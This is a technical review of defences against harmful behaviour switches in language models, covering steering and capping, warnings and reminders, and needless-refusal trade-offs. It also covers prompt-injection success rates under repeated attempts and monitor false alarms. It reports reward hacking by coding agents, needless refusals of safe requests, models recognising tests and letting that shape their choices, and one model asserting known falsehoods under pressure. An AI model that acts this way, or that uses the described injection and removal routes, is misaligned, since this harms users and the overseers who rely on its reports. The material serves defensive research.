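Most requests to a deployed model are harmless, so the effect on them largely determines what a safeguard costs. This illustration applies three methods to the same projections, where 5 is the lowest acceptable value:

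| Projection before | Constant steering: always add 2 | Conditional steering: add 4 if below 5 | Capping: floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 4.9 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 5 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Constant steering changes every request, including the one at 8 that needed no correction, so users always get its full side effects. Conditional steering leaves that request unchanged but applies full-strength steering on a false alarm. Capping also leaves it unchanged, and it corrects a request just below the floor only slightly, so false alarms do little damage.

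Another option is to calculate a separate strength for each input. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest strength that keeps the model's state within the range observed for prompts with the desired behaviour. This method had the best average steering score on five of the six models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters. On the sixth, the best was a conditional method that steers only when a classifier's output passes a threshold. Constant steering did worse in most cases, but Vogels and colleagues tried it at only two strengths, so they may have missed its best setting.

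Capping may affect ordinary requests more than the table suggests. Lu and colleagues report that their floor is close to the average projection of normal assistant replies, so many normal replies must contain tokens whose projections fall below it. Capping corrects these tokens too, because the rule applies at every token. The corrections are probably small, which would explain why the benchmark scores held up.

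Any method that acts only on a warning sign can also miss an attack that does not produce one. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) makes this argument about defences that intervene only when the model's state looks different from a harmless reference, and adds that checking every token does not help if the context has looked harmless from the start. Capping has the same weakness, because it does not change a harmful reply whose projection is above the floor.

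### Later tests of capping

The floor may not transfer to other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) calculated a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Two separate calculations of the English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.97, so random variation explains little of the difference.

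Yoo and colleagues then compared the model's average normal state in each language with the floor calculated from English. The average was above the floor in English and below it in all 30 other languages. Capping would therefore change ordinary replies in those 30 languages, and would change them more in languages with less text on the web. For a Swahili speaker, capping with the English floor would be closer to constant steering. The researchers inferred this from the projections and did not run capping itself, so its effect on the quality of the replies is unknown.

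The direction may transfer across languages better than the floor. Yoo and colleagues steered the model towards the assistant end of the axis during harmful role-play requests in nine languages, and the rate of harmful help fell from 51% to 23%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one changed the rate by only about two percentage points. A developer might therefore be able to keep the English axis and recalculate only the floor, but someone would need to test this with capping.

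Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used capping against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. They ran Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent on tasks whose faulty tests it could pass only by cheating. They built a vector from sentences in which the model cheated and sentences in which it declined to, then set an upper limit on the projection onto that vector.

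Meek and colleagues noticed that the projection was especially volatile shortly before the model cheated. Capping suits these brief spikes because it can cut them off without changing the rest of a run that may last 80,000 tokens. The researchers report that their interventions significantly reduced reward hacking without a comparable loss of coherence or capability. Vectors from the coding tasks also reduced reward hacking in other kinds of task.

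They also put a written list of rules against reward hacking in the prompt, and this worked well. They expect such instructions to become less effective in very long contexts, which would be a reason to prefer capping or to use both.

### Effects on other safeguards

Steering for one purpose can make a model less safe in other ways. *TrustMI* (2026) trained steering on everyday conversations to make an assistant trust its user more or less. The training compared pairs of helpful replies and included no harmful requests. Yet steering towards more trust increased harmful behaviour in most of the six models tested, and steering towards less trust reduced it in all six.

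The side effect depended on whether someone asked the model to do something harmful. Models steered towards trust were more likely to hand over confidential documents when an outsider requested them, but no more likely to attempt blackmail, which nobody had requested. A company that steers its assistant to be less suspicious could therefore also make it easier to manipulate, and might not notice if it tested only for harm the model initiates.

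Comparing vectors does not reliably reveal such side effects. Raj steered one behaviour at a time and measured the other six, making 1,176 measurements in total. Vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to push behaviour the same way, but the correlation was weak (0.29). The size of the cosine similarity was almost unrelated to the size of the side effect. A developer therefore has to repeat the full set of safety tests with steering switched on, even if the new vector is nearly perpendicular to the one for refusal.

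Steering away from a bad trait can backfire during training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a model in a way that made it broadly misaligned. Steering it away from a misaligned persona throughout training raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same length lowered the rate. In another experiment, which trained far fewer parameters, removing the persona's direction from the activations reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. In both experiments the model could adapt to the intervention as it learned, which a finished model cannot do.

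## Warnings, reminders and examples added to prevent a switch

Developers who can't steer or cap a model can still add protective text. It comes in five main kinds:

| Protective text | Where it goes | How it may work |
|---|---|---|
| System instruction | Before the conversation | Sets standing rules, such as when to refuse |
| Warning | Before the user's input, after it, or both | Says that the input may be a trick |
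| Refusal examples | Before the input, as earlier exchanges | Give the model a pattern of refusing to continue |
| Conversation reminder | Between later turns | Brings an early instruction back near the latest message |
| Reasoning reminder | Inside the reasoning a model writes before its answer | Becomes part of the text that leads to the answer |

### Warnings and refusal examples on Claude 2.0

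In 2024, Anil and colleagues compared warnings with refusal examples. They gave Claude 2.0 between 8 and 205 harmful examples, followed by one of 256 harmful questions. In one condition, they put 20 other harmful questions, each with a refusal from Claude 2.0, before the harmful examples. In another, they put a warning of about 60 words before the examples and an 11-word reminder after the final question. The warning said the question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that Claude was free to refuse. The reminder told it to "only reply if it does not conflict with your principles".

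With 205 harmful examples and no defence, Claude gave harmful answers 61% of the time. Refusal examples lowered this to 54% and warnings to 2%, which are drops of about 0.3 and 4.3 in log-odds. The pattern was similar at shorter lengths. According to the main text, these figures are for questions about deception, but the appendix describes questions from every category.

Anil and colleagues did not measure whether either defence makes the model less useful for ordinary requests. A model that refused every request would score 0% on this test, so the 2% alone doesn't show that the warnings are practical.

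### Why the results differ so much

The two defences differed in several ways. The final reminder came right before Claude's answer, while all the harmful examples came between the refusals and the answer. There were also ten times as many harmful examples as refusals. A warning is also an instruction, which chat models are trained to follow, while an example only illustrates a behaviour. Testing the warning without the final reminder, or moving the refusals next to the question, would help separate the effects of these differences.

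Another result from the same paper suggests why refusal examples might have only a weak effect. After Anil and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 2.0 against many-shot prompts, examples of harmless replies no longer made such replies more likely, although examples of harmful replies still had their effect. If ordinary safety training has a similar result, adding 20 more refusals to a chat model's prompt would do little to make it refuse.

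The joint log-odds model of Bigelow and colleagues predicts the weak effect of the refusals fairly well. It subtracts the number of desired examples from the number of undesired ones and, with α = 0.5, divides the result by the square root of the total. Adding 20 refusals to 205 harmful examples therefore lowers the evidence for harmful output from √205 = 14.3 to 185/√225 = 12.3, the same as removing 53 harmful examples. The rate of harmful answers rose from almost zero at 5 examples to 61% at 205, or about 11 percentage points per doubling, so removing 53 examples should lower it by about 5 points. The measured drop was 7 points. The value of α is only illustrative, but values from 0 to 0.7 give drops of 2 to 9 points.

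The same model can't predict the effect of a warning, because it has no rule for converting an instruction into a change in log-odds. Once the effect has been measured, the model can extrapolate from it. If the warnings always lower the log-odds of a harmful answer by 4.3, then with α = 0.5 and γ = 1, harmful answers would reach even odds at about 330 examples, so the warnings would delay the switch without preventing it. Anil and colleagues stopped at 205 examples, so they did not test this.

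Johnson and Huo's attention formula fits both results poorly. Because it ignores order, about 70 words of warning would have to outweigh 205 harmful exchanges for the warning to work. The formula also implies that desired output, such as refusals, can make a switch happen earlier, but in the experiment refusals helped slightly to prevent it. These results don't test the formula strictly, because nobody has published the vectors for Claude 2.0.

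### Needless refusals

Protective text can reduce harmful answers by helping a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these effects. Let H be the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and F the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Then

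d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means that refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied this method to 13 models, using system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification. The average c was 0.553 with prompts that prioritised answering and 0.302 with prompts that prioritised refusing, and it was higher with the answering prompts in every model. More explicit wording lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363 but left d′ at about 2.4. The results for the newest models are rough, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for the open models.

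With d′ at 2.4, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, then in every 100,000 requests the model refuses about 7 more unsafe ones and about 2,700 more safe ones. The increase in refusals of safe requests would probably be smaller in real use, because many of the safe requests in the test contain words that make them look unsafe. In the joint model, a prompt that lowers c acts like a change in the starting log-odds for every request, safe or unsafe.

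*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a much more detailed safety prompt. The prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but it also raised needless refusals of safe requests from 13.2% to 24.0%. By these figures, d′ rose from 1.34 to 1.50, which could easily be chance with 450 requests, while c fell from 0.44 to −0.04. A fine-tuned version of the model needlessly refused only 3.6–9.2% of safe requests, but its safety gain was smaller.

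Narrow rules can cause far fewer needless refusals. *SkillShield* (2026) describes security rules for the prompts of coding agents, tested with six models on 731 harmless programming tasks. Rules that mostly named specific dangerous command patterns caused refusals in 0.11–0.14% of tasks on average. Broader rules, derived from earlier failures, caused refusals in up to 1.49% on average, because harmless tasks sometimes share warning signs with dangerous ones. The test covered only the first response to each task, so it would have missed cases where a rule made an agent give up partway through.

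Safety reminders can also make a model less accurate on ordinary tasks. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a self-reminder, a safety instruction closely related to Anil and colleagues' warning, on small open models. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 81% to 48% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 80% to 75% in Qwen2 7B and from 55% to 54% in Mistral 7B. On safe requests that contained alarming words, the self-reminder raised Llama's full refusals from 4.8% to 11.7% and lowered Qwen's from 8.0% to 2.4%. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt with few side effects in one model will have few in another.

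### How fast an instruction loses its influence

As a conversation grows, an instruction at its start competes with more text for the model's attention. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token instruction would get half the weight in a context of 200 tokens and 1% in a context of 10,000. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) proposed this loss of attention as a cause of instruction drift and described two remedies. One repeats the system prompt before some or all user messages, where the user can't see it. The other runs the model with and without the prompt and multiplies the difference between the two sets of log-probabilities. If the prompt lowers the log-odds of an undesired word by 2, a multiplier of 1.5 lowers them by 3 instead.

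The measured rate of decline varies widely. In *DIAL* (2026), an instruction to include a particular concept appeared only in the first of ten turns. By turn 10, two methods that relied on this text scored 0.14 and 0.20 for the concept, compared with 0.16 with no instruction. A steering method that acted on every token still scored 0.69, down from 1.13 at turn 2.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a test called SEQUOR, in which the decline over 50-turn dialogues was slower. From the first turn to the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single rule about style, language or format, and by more than 38% with several rules at once. Giving the model a replacement rule halfway through restored the original accuracy, but accuracy then fell faster than before.

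Some recent models' compliance with instructions hardly declines over shorter conversations. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a standing rule such as always answering in three bullet points. Later messages stayed on the subject but never repeated the rule. On average, the models completed the task and followed the rule in 90.9% of cases at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. The overall rate ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a further test without Gemini, compliance was 90.3% at turn 50.

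Zhu and Yuan also checked whether the models had forgotten the rule when they broke it. They copied the conversation just before each failure and asked the model to state the rule, which it could do in 70 of 79 cases. The gap between recalling and following rules was clearest for numerical rules. At turn 50, the models recalled all of them but followed only 79%. Attention decay therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least if it means that the model can no longer find the instruction.

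A decline may also stop before it leads to a switch. In *Drift No More?* (2025), the difference between a model's behaviour and its goal levelled off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, and goal reminders reduced it. If the difference levels off below the switching point, a longer conversation alone won't cause a lasting switch. A reminder could then help by lowering the level at which the difference settles, even if it doesn't slow the initial decline.

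### What to repeat, and how often

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of reminders. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Every four turns, the same four models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 on a clinical questionnaire. Output counted as undesired when the student no longer showed the assigned symptoms, so the results concern loss of a role, not harmful answers.

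| Text added | When | Final score (from about 27) | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed schedule | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | After measured drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full role description | Fixed schedule | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full role description | After measured drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction tailored to the drift | After measured drift | 18.9 | 87% |

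On the fixed schedule, the program added text after turns 8, 16 and 24. When it instead waited until it measured drift, the results were no better overall, and it typically added text four or five times. Increasing the fixed schedule from three additions to five made little difference. With the full description, the average loss per rating fell only from 2.19 points to 2.12.

Each reminder helped only briefly. Between two ratings, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points when the program added the full description and fell by an average of 5.2 when it added nothing, although the second average includes the steep early decline before any reminder. The program deleted every reminder after the next reply, so the score may have fallen again because the text was gone rather than because the model stopped attending to it.

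In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the effects lasted much longer when the text stayed in the context. They used 57 real sessions with coding assistants, some with thousands of steps. After such a session, many models answered questions about themselves more personally than usual, for example by naming a favourite programming language. Ding and colleagues inserted a reminder of about 78 tokens that the model was an AI without preferences, along with one example of a correctly formatted command. In Claude Sonnet 5, the inserted text still worked about 100 messages later, and repeating it every 30 messages brought no clear benefit. The effect of restating the session's original goal faded.

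They also tested reminders with the same structure but irrelevant content, such as unit conversions:

| Text added for Claude Sonnet 5 | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Irrelevant reminders, three versions | 1.90–2.16 |
| Identity reminder and formatting example, once | 2.91 |
| Identity reminder and formatting rule, before the session and before the question | 2.99 |

Irrelevant text produced between a quarter and nearly half of the improvement. A study that compares a reminder only with no reminder will therefore overstate the effect of the reminder's wording. The same problem may affect Zhu and Yuan's finding that restating a broken rule fully restored compliance in 53% of Gemini's failures and 67–100% of the other models' failures.

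The best results in both reminder experiments have another weakness, because the added text targeted the behaviour being tested. Leins and colleagues based the tailored instruction on ratings from the same questionnaire they used to measure success. Ding and colleagues' reminder told the model that it had no preferences, and the test then asked for its preferences. Both results show that text can correct a behaviour identified in advance. A general safety reminder has to work for behaviours that nobody has listed, so its effect could be closer to that of the two-sentence reminder.

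None of this gives a fixed interval for reminders. One reminder may be enough for a hundred messages if the application can keep it in the context. If the application deletes or clips old text, it has to add the reminder again each time.

### Whether position matters

Added text seems to work best close to the answer. *Instruction Capacity* reports that when a model has to meet many requirements at once, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brings compliance back to 90–100%. Anil and colleagues' successful warning also ended right before the answer, as did the best-scoring reminder in Ding and colleagues' test. But all three also repeated or reinforced the text, so they don't isolate the effect of position.

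A developer can place a reminder even closer to the output by writing it into the model's reasoning. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) compares a safety reminder in the prompt with one at the start of the reasoning in R1-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. In a worked example, the reminder in the reasoning led to a safe answer and the one in the prompt did not. Attention to the safety instruction was also higher when the reminder was in the reasoning. The example illustrates the mechanism but is only a single case, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

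*How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) describes a method that chooses the moment automatically:

1. After each line of reasoning, the program calculates the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Low entropy means that the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens.
2. If the entropy is below a threshold, the program inserts a randomly chosen safety phrase and lets the model continue.
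3. It stops inserting phrases once it reaches a set maximum, or when the reasoning ends.

Both methods require control over the text the model generates, which many hosted services don't offer for reasoning.

A developer with access to the model can increase the attention an instruction receives. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with an instruction to answer only in French. Over eight turns with an English-speaking user, 78% of conversations stayed entirely in French without extra attention and 84–91% with it. With 32 conversations per condition, these differences could be chance. In a separate test with long single replies, the extra attention clearly raised the share of replies that started discussing the instruction itself, from 19% to 56–69%.

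### How protective text can backfire

Zhang and colleagues measured how often six small models accepted about 200 unsafe requests with various defences. These are the acceptance rates for three kinds of protective text, one of which told the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness:

| Model | No defence | Refusal examples | Self-reminder | Safety first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 13.0% | 21.0% | 7.5% |
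| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | 12.5% | – | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 25.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 10.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 31.5% | 26.0% | 33.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 18.6% |

In 9 of the 17 combinations, the model accepted more unsafe requests with the protective text than without it. Most of these increases are small enough to be chance, but Llama's increase with the safety-first instruction is too large for that. Its acceptance rate more than tripled, although the same instruction cut the rate by more than half in DeepSeek, Mistral and Phi. These were direct requests, so the table doesn't show how the defences would perform against an attacker who knew about them or against a long series of harmful examples.

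The attention formula handles negation poorly, so it predicts that a warning that names the unwanted content, such as "Do not say that the Earth is flat", could make the switch happen earlier. Nobody appears to have measured n\* with and without such a warning, but several experiments have tested whether a model can avoid a word after being told not to use it.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that models told not to use a word often use it anyway, for example answering "Paris" when asked to name the capital of France without saying "Paris". Across 2,500 prompts, the instruction lowered the word's probability much less in the failures than in the successes, and sometimes not at all. This is mostly a failure to suppress a word that was already the obvious answer, and isn't evidence that the instruction made the word more likely.

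*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) reports a rebound towards a forbidden concept immediately after the instruction to avoid it. The rebound was stronger when the text that followed was longer or related in meaning, and repetition helped to suppress the concept. The effect of longer text would be a problem for a warning at the start of a long conversation, and the effect of repetition would be a reason to repeat the warning.

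*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found a much weaker effect. Models mentioned the concept in 10% of outputs when the prompt did not refer to it, and in none when the prompt told them to avoid it. With the instruction, the text was still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. The instruction therefore worked, with a small side effect that would rarely matter for safety. Developers need not take this risk when they can describe the wanted behaviour instead.

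A reminder can also restore one behaviour while disrupting another. When Ding and colleagues used the identity reminder without the formatting example, the models returned to their usual reserve but added explanations, so they followed the rule to output a single command in only about 30% of cases. With the example included, they followed it at least 93% of the time.

Reminders can go out of date. Zhu and Yuan had a program place the active rule before each request, which recovered 62% of the lost compliance and added 13% to the number of tokens. They then let the user change or cancel the rule without updating the program's copy. The models followed the old rule in 74.3% of these cases, and in none when the program updated its copy.

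## How robust these methods are in deployed models

In most of the experiments so far, one research team controlled the model, the prompt and the entire conversation history. In a deployed product, a provider runs the model, a developer writes the standing instructions, users add messages, and the model may read documents written by strangers. Some of these people want undesired output and can try more than once to get it.

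### Who can use each method

| Method | Access it requires | Who has it for a hosted model | Who has it for a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and reminders | A place in the context | Developers, users, authors of documents | The same people |
| Fitting N\* | Token probabilities, or a great many samples | The provider, and developers if the provider returns probabilities | Anyone who runs it |
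| Calculating n\* | Reading activations | The provider | Anyone who runs it |
| Steering and capping | Changing activations | The provider | Anyone who runs it |

Text that a user or a web page adds to the context can contradict an earlier protective warning, but it cannot remove steering or capping. These methods therefore protect a company that runs the model itself against its users, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the capping step or steer the model in the opposite direction.

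A developer who builds on a hosted model often gets back only text, so they can't calculate n\*. They can estimate N\* from sampled replies, but this takes an enormous number of samples when undesired answers are rare. Johnson and Huo likewise could not obtain ChatGPT-4o's internal vectors.

Text added by others can counteract a developer's protective text. The developer's instructions usually come first, while messages and documents come later, closer to the answer, where added text seems to have the most effect. The developer can insert a reminder after each document if the program can tell where the document ends.

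### When opposing context keeps growing

An instruction or steering vector that lowers the log-odds of undesired output by a fixed amount delays the switch, but enough opposing context can outweigh it. In the joint log-odds model of Bigelow and colleagues, with the same illustrative values as before, the log-odds start at −6 and rise by the square root of the number of undesired examples, so the odds are even at N\* = 36. A protective shift of −2 raises N\* to 64, which means 28 more examples bring the undesired answer back to even odds.

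| Protective shift | N\* | Further examples that undo it | Length of those examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | – | – |
| −2 | 64 | 28 | 3,500 tokens |
| −4 | 100 | 64 | 8,000 tokens |
| −6 | 144 | 108 | 13,500 tokens |

The lengths assume 125 tokens per example, as in Ackerman and Panickssery's estimate that 256 examples take up 32,000 tokens.

Each extra unit of steering against the undesired output raises N\*, the number of examples at which the odds are even, by more than the one before. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the log-odds responded linearly to steering only at strengths between −3 and 3. If each unit of strength shifts the log-odds by two, the largest shift in that range is −6, which gives an N\* of 144. The model's context window holds 128,000 tokens, or about 1,024 such examples, and raising N\* to that number would take a shift of −26. A context of 1,024 examples is far longer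 than the 128 that Bigelow and colleagues tested, and the real curve may flatten earlier. Still, a defence that works in a short context could easily fail in a full one.

The shift of −2 moved N\* by 28 examples, but it keeps the model within a strict limit for only one example. If a developer allows one undesired answer in a thousand, the limit is at log-odds of −6.9. With the shift, the log-odds start at −8, reach −7 after one example and pass the limit with the second.

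Restricting the context avoids the problem. If a program limits untrusted text to the length of 16 examples, the log-odds with the same shift can't rise above −4, a probability of 1.8%. Activation capping may also be more robust than constant steering, because it returns the projection to the same floor however far the context pushes it. But it controls only one direction in the residual stream, and Lu and colleagues tested it on role-play prompts and a few replayed conversations, not on hundreds of opposing examples.

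### Repeated attempts

An attacker doesn't need to reach N\*. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in k = 200 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A probability of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.6, far below even odds. To keep the chance of any success in 200 attempts below 1%, a developer would have to reduce the probability per attempt to about 0.005%, or log-odds of −9.9.

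Tests of prompt injection show how far real attempts depart from this calculation. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model follow them instead of the user's. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports those from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic described its tests of that model. The last column gives the results that independent attempts would produce.

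| Model | One attempt | More attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |

For Opus 4.5, a calculation that assumes attempts are independent gives nearly the right success rate at ten attempts but one far too high at 100. This is probably because some targets fail within a few attempts while others withstand almost all of them, so the average success rate of 4.7% per attempt is not typical of either group.

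The setting made an even bigger difference. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6, even without safeguards. On the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a shift of about one unit of log-odds. Developers therefore can't apply a robustness figure from one product to another, even when both use the same model.

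An attacker who sees the result of each attempt can also adjust the next one. Tests with a fixed set of prompts, including the tests of capping and of warnings on Claude 2.0, don't account for this, so a determined attacker could probably succeed more often than their results suggest.

### What system cards report about current models

Resistance to injected instructions has improved quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result to date on an external Gray Swan benchmark. A month later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

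These results are strong, but they don't rule out failures. Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, if the scenarios fairly represent what browser agents encounter. A success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts would rise to about 24% after 200 if attempts were independent, although the figures for Opus 4.5 suggest a smaller rise. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

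Progress in long conversations is harder to judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations. Opus 5 was safer with the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, than through the API without a system prompt. In the joint model, such a prompt lowers the starting log-odds, so an API conversation without a comparable prompt starts closer to the switching point.

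OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model from September. In a separate overview, OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request, which checking single messages could miss. It also refused fewer harmless requests, so the gain did not come simply from refusing more. But six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

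Models increasingly recognise tests, which is one reason for caution. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found signs that the model internally treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, compared with 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the card offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

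Recognising a test could greatly change how often a model produces undesired output. If it lowered the log-odds of such output by 2, a rate of 1.8% in the test would correspond to 12% in real use. It could also raise the rate, since a model might treat a harmful action in an obvious simulation as harmless.

None of these figures gives a switching point. An attack success rate measures how many attempts ended badly, but not how many acceptable steps came first or how much opposing text it took. A model that switches after three messages and one that switches after thirty can get the same score in a test of forty messages. Different kinds of injected context are also covered separately. The outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 discusses harmlessness and prompt injection in agents in different chapters. But a real assistant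 may read web pages for a distressed user while having a long conversation with them.

Providers could fill this gap by running the same scenario with several amounts of opposing text and reporting the rate of undesired output at each. They have the token probabilities, so they could also publish log-odds for outcomes too rare to estimate by counting samples.

### Memory limits, tools, hidden reasoning and updates

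Memory limits can remove protective text as well as harmful text. Suppose a program keeps only the latest part of a conversation, with room for 50 undesired examples, and an instruction at the start lowers the log-odds of undesired output by 2. While the instruction remains, the log-odds are −8 + √50 = −0.9, a probability of 28%. If the program drops the instruction along with the oldest messages, the log-odds rise to 1.1, a probability of 75%. The developer can prevent this by making the program always keep the instruction. Steering doesn't have this weakness because the program reapplies it at every step.

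Summaries are riskier than clipping, because an attacker's text can enter the stored summary and redirect later output, as in Kaplanski's overwrite tests.

**Tool outputs** add text that neither the developer nor the user has read. A single search can return thousands of tokens, so the amount of injected text depends on what the tool finds. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, tool outputs influenced Grok 4.1 much less than its own earlier replies did, but this was not true of Gemini 3.1 Pro. An N\* fitted to the assistant's replies could therefore be far too low for Grok's tool outputs and about right for Gemini's.

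**Hidden reasoning** makes n\* difficult to measure from outside. A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences before its visible answer, and the provider may show only a summary or nothing. If the visible answer is undesired from its first sentence, the measured n\* would be 0, even if a long run of acceptable reasoning came before it. Undesired reasoning can also come before an acceptable answer. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. A test of only the final answer can't detect such reasoning.

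**Model updates** can invalidate every measurement. A new version has different activations, so a developer has to recalculate B, D and any steering vector, and refit the joint model's four parameters. Updates don't always make models more resistant to injected text. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts to assert claims it knew to be false.

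A provider can also correct a weakness without changing the model itself. Anthropic's June card reports weaknesses in child safety that the company largely addressed by updating the claude.ai system prompt. It also planned to address them in the training of later models. Until then, these updates protected people who used claude.ai, but not necessarily those who used the same model through another company's product.

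### The attention formula as a live warning

Johnson and Huo propose running their formula as a live monitor on phones and other devices that work offline, where no outside filter checks the output. Doctors, lawyers and soldiers may have good reasons to keep a model disconnected, such as protecting patient records or client files. The monitor would work in three steps:

1. Before release, the developer calculates B and D for each subject from sample phrases and stores them on the device.
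2. While the model writes, the program compares the state of the conversation with both vectors.
3. The program recalculates n\* and raises an alarm if it falls below a chosen threshold.

This would take very little compute. In GPT-2, comparing one vector with B and D takes about 1,500 multiplications, while producing a token takes over 100 million. The developer can revise the phrases without retraining the model, and a near-tie between the two dot products indicates that the forecast is unreliable. A model that never changes has an advantage here because its B and D stay valid.

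On the device, the program can read the activations, so the access problem also disappears. In the *Fusion-fission* paper, Johnson and Huo suggest the same kind of warning for large chatbots, where only the provider could run it.

The monitor's accuracy is much more doubtful. In the tests on phone-sized models, most switches were immediate, so the monitor had no time to warn before the undesired output began. The program could still block the reply before showing it, but the evidence that the monitor can warn several sentences ahead comes from only about five cases.

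False alarms are a bigger concern. In the same tests, the vectors flagged every output that contained an undesired sentence, but they also flagged the only two that seem not to have contained one. Both included negations, which a health assistant that corrects myths would produce frequently.

Even a much better monitor would raise mostly false alarms if undesired output were rare. Sensitivity is the share of undesired replies that a monitor flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it doesn't flag. Suppose both are 90%, and 1% of replies are undesired. Out of 10,000 replies, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 undesired ones and 990 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

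| Specificity | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 99.9% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

If only one reply in a thousand is undesired, fewer than 1% of the replies flagged at 90% specificity are actually undesired. Showing that specificity is at least 99% takes about 300 acceptable replies with no false alarms, far more than Johnson and Huo's test contained.

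Covering several subjects makes the problem worse. B and D for vaccines don't apply to investment fraud, so a general assistant needs many pairs of vectors. If 20 monitors run side by side, each with a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent, 88% of acceptable replies will set off at least one alarm. The program could first identify the subject and use only the matching pair, but then it depends on identifying the subject correctly.

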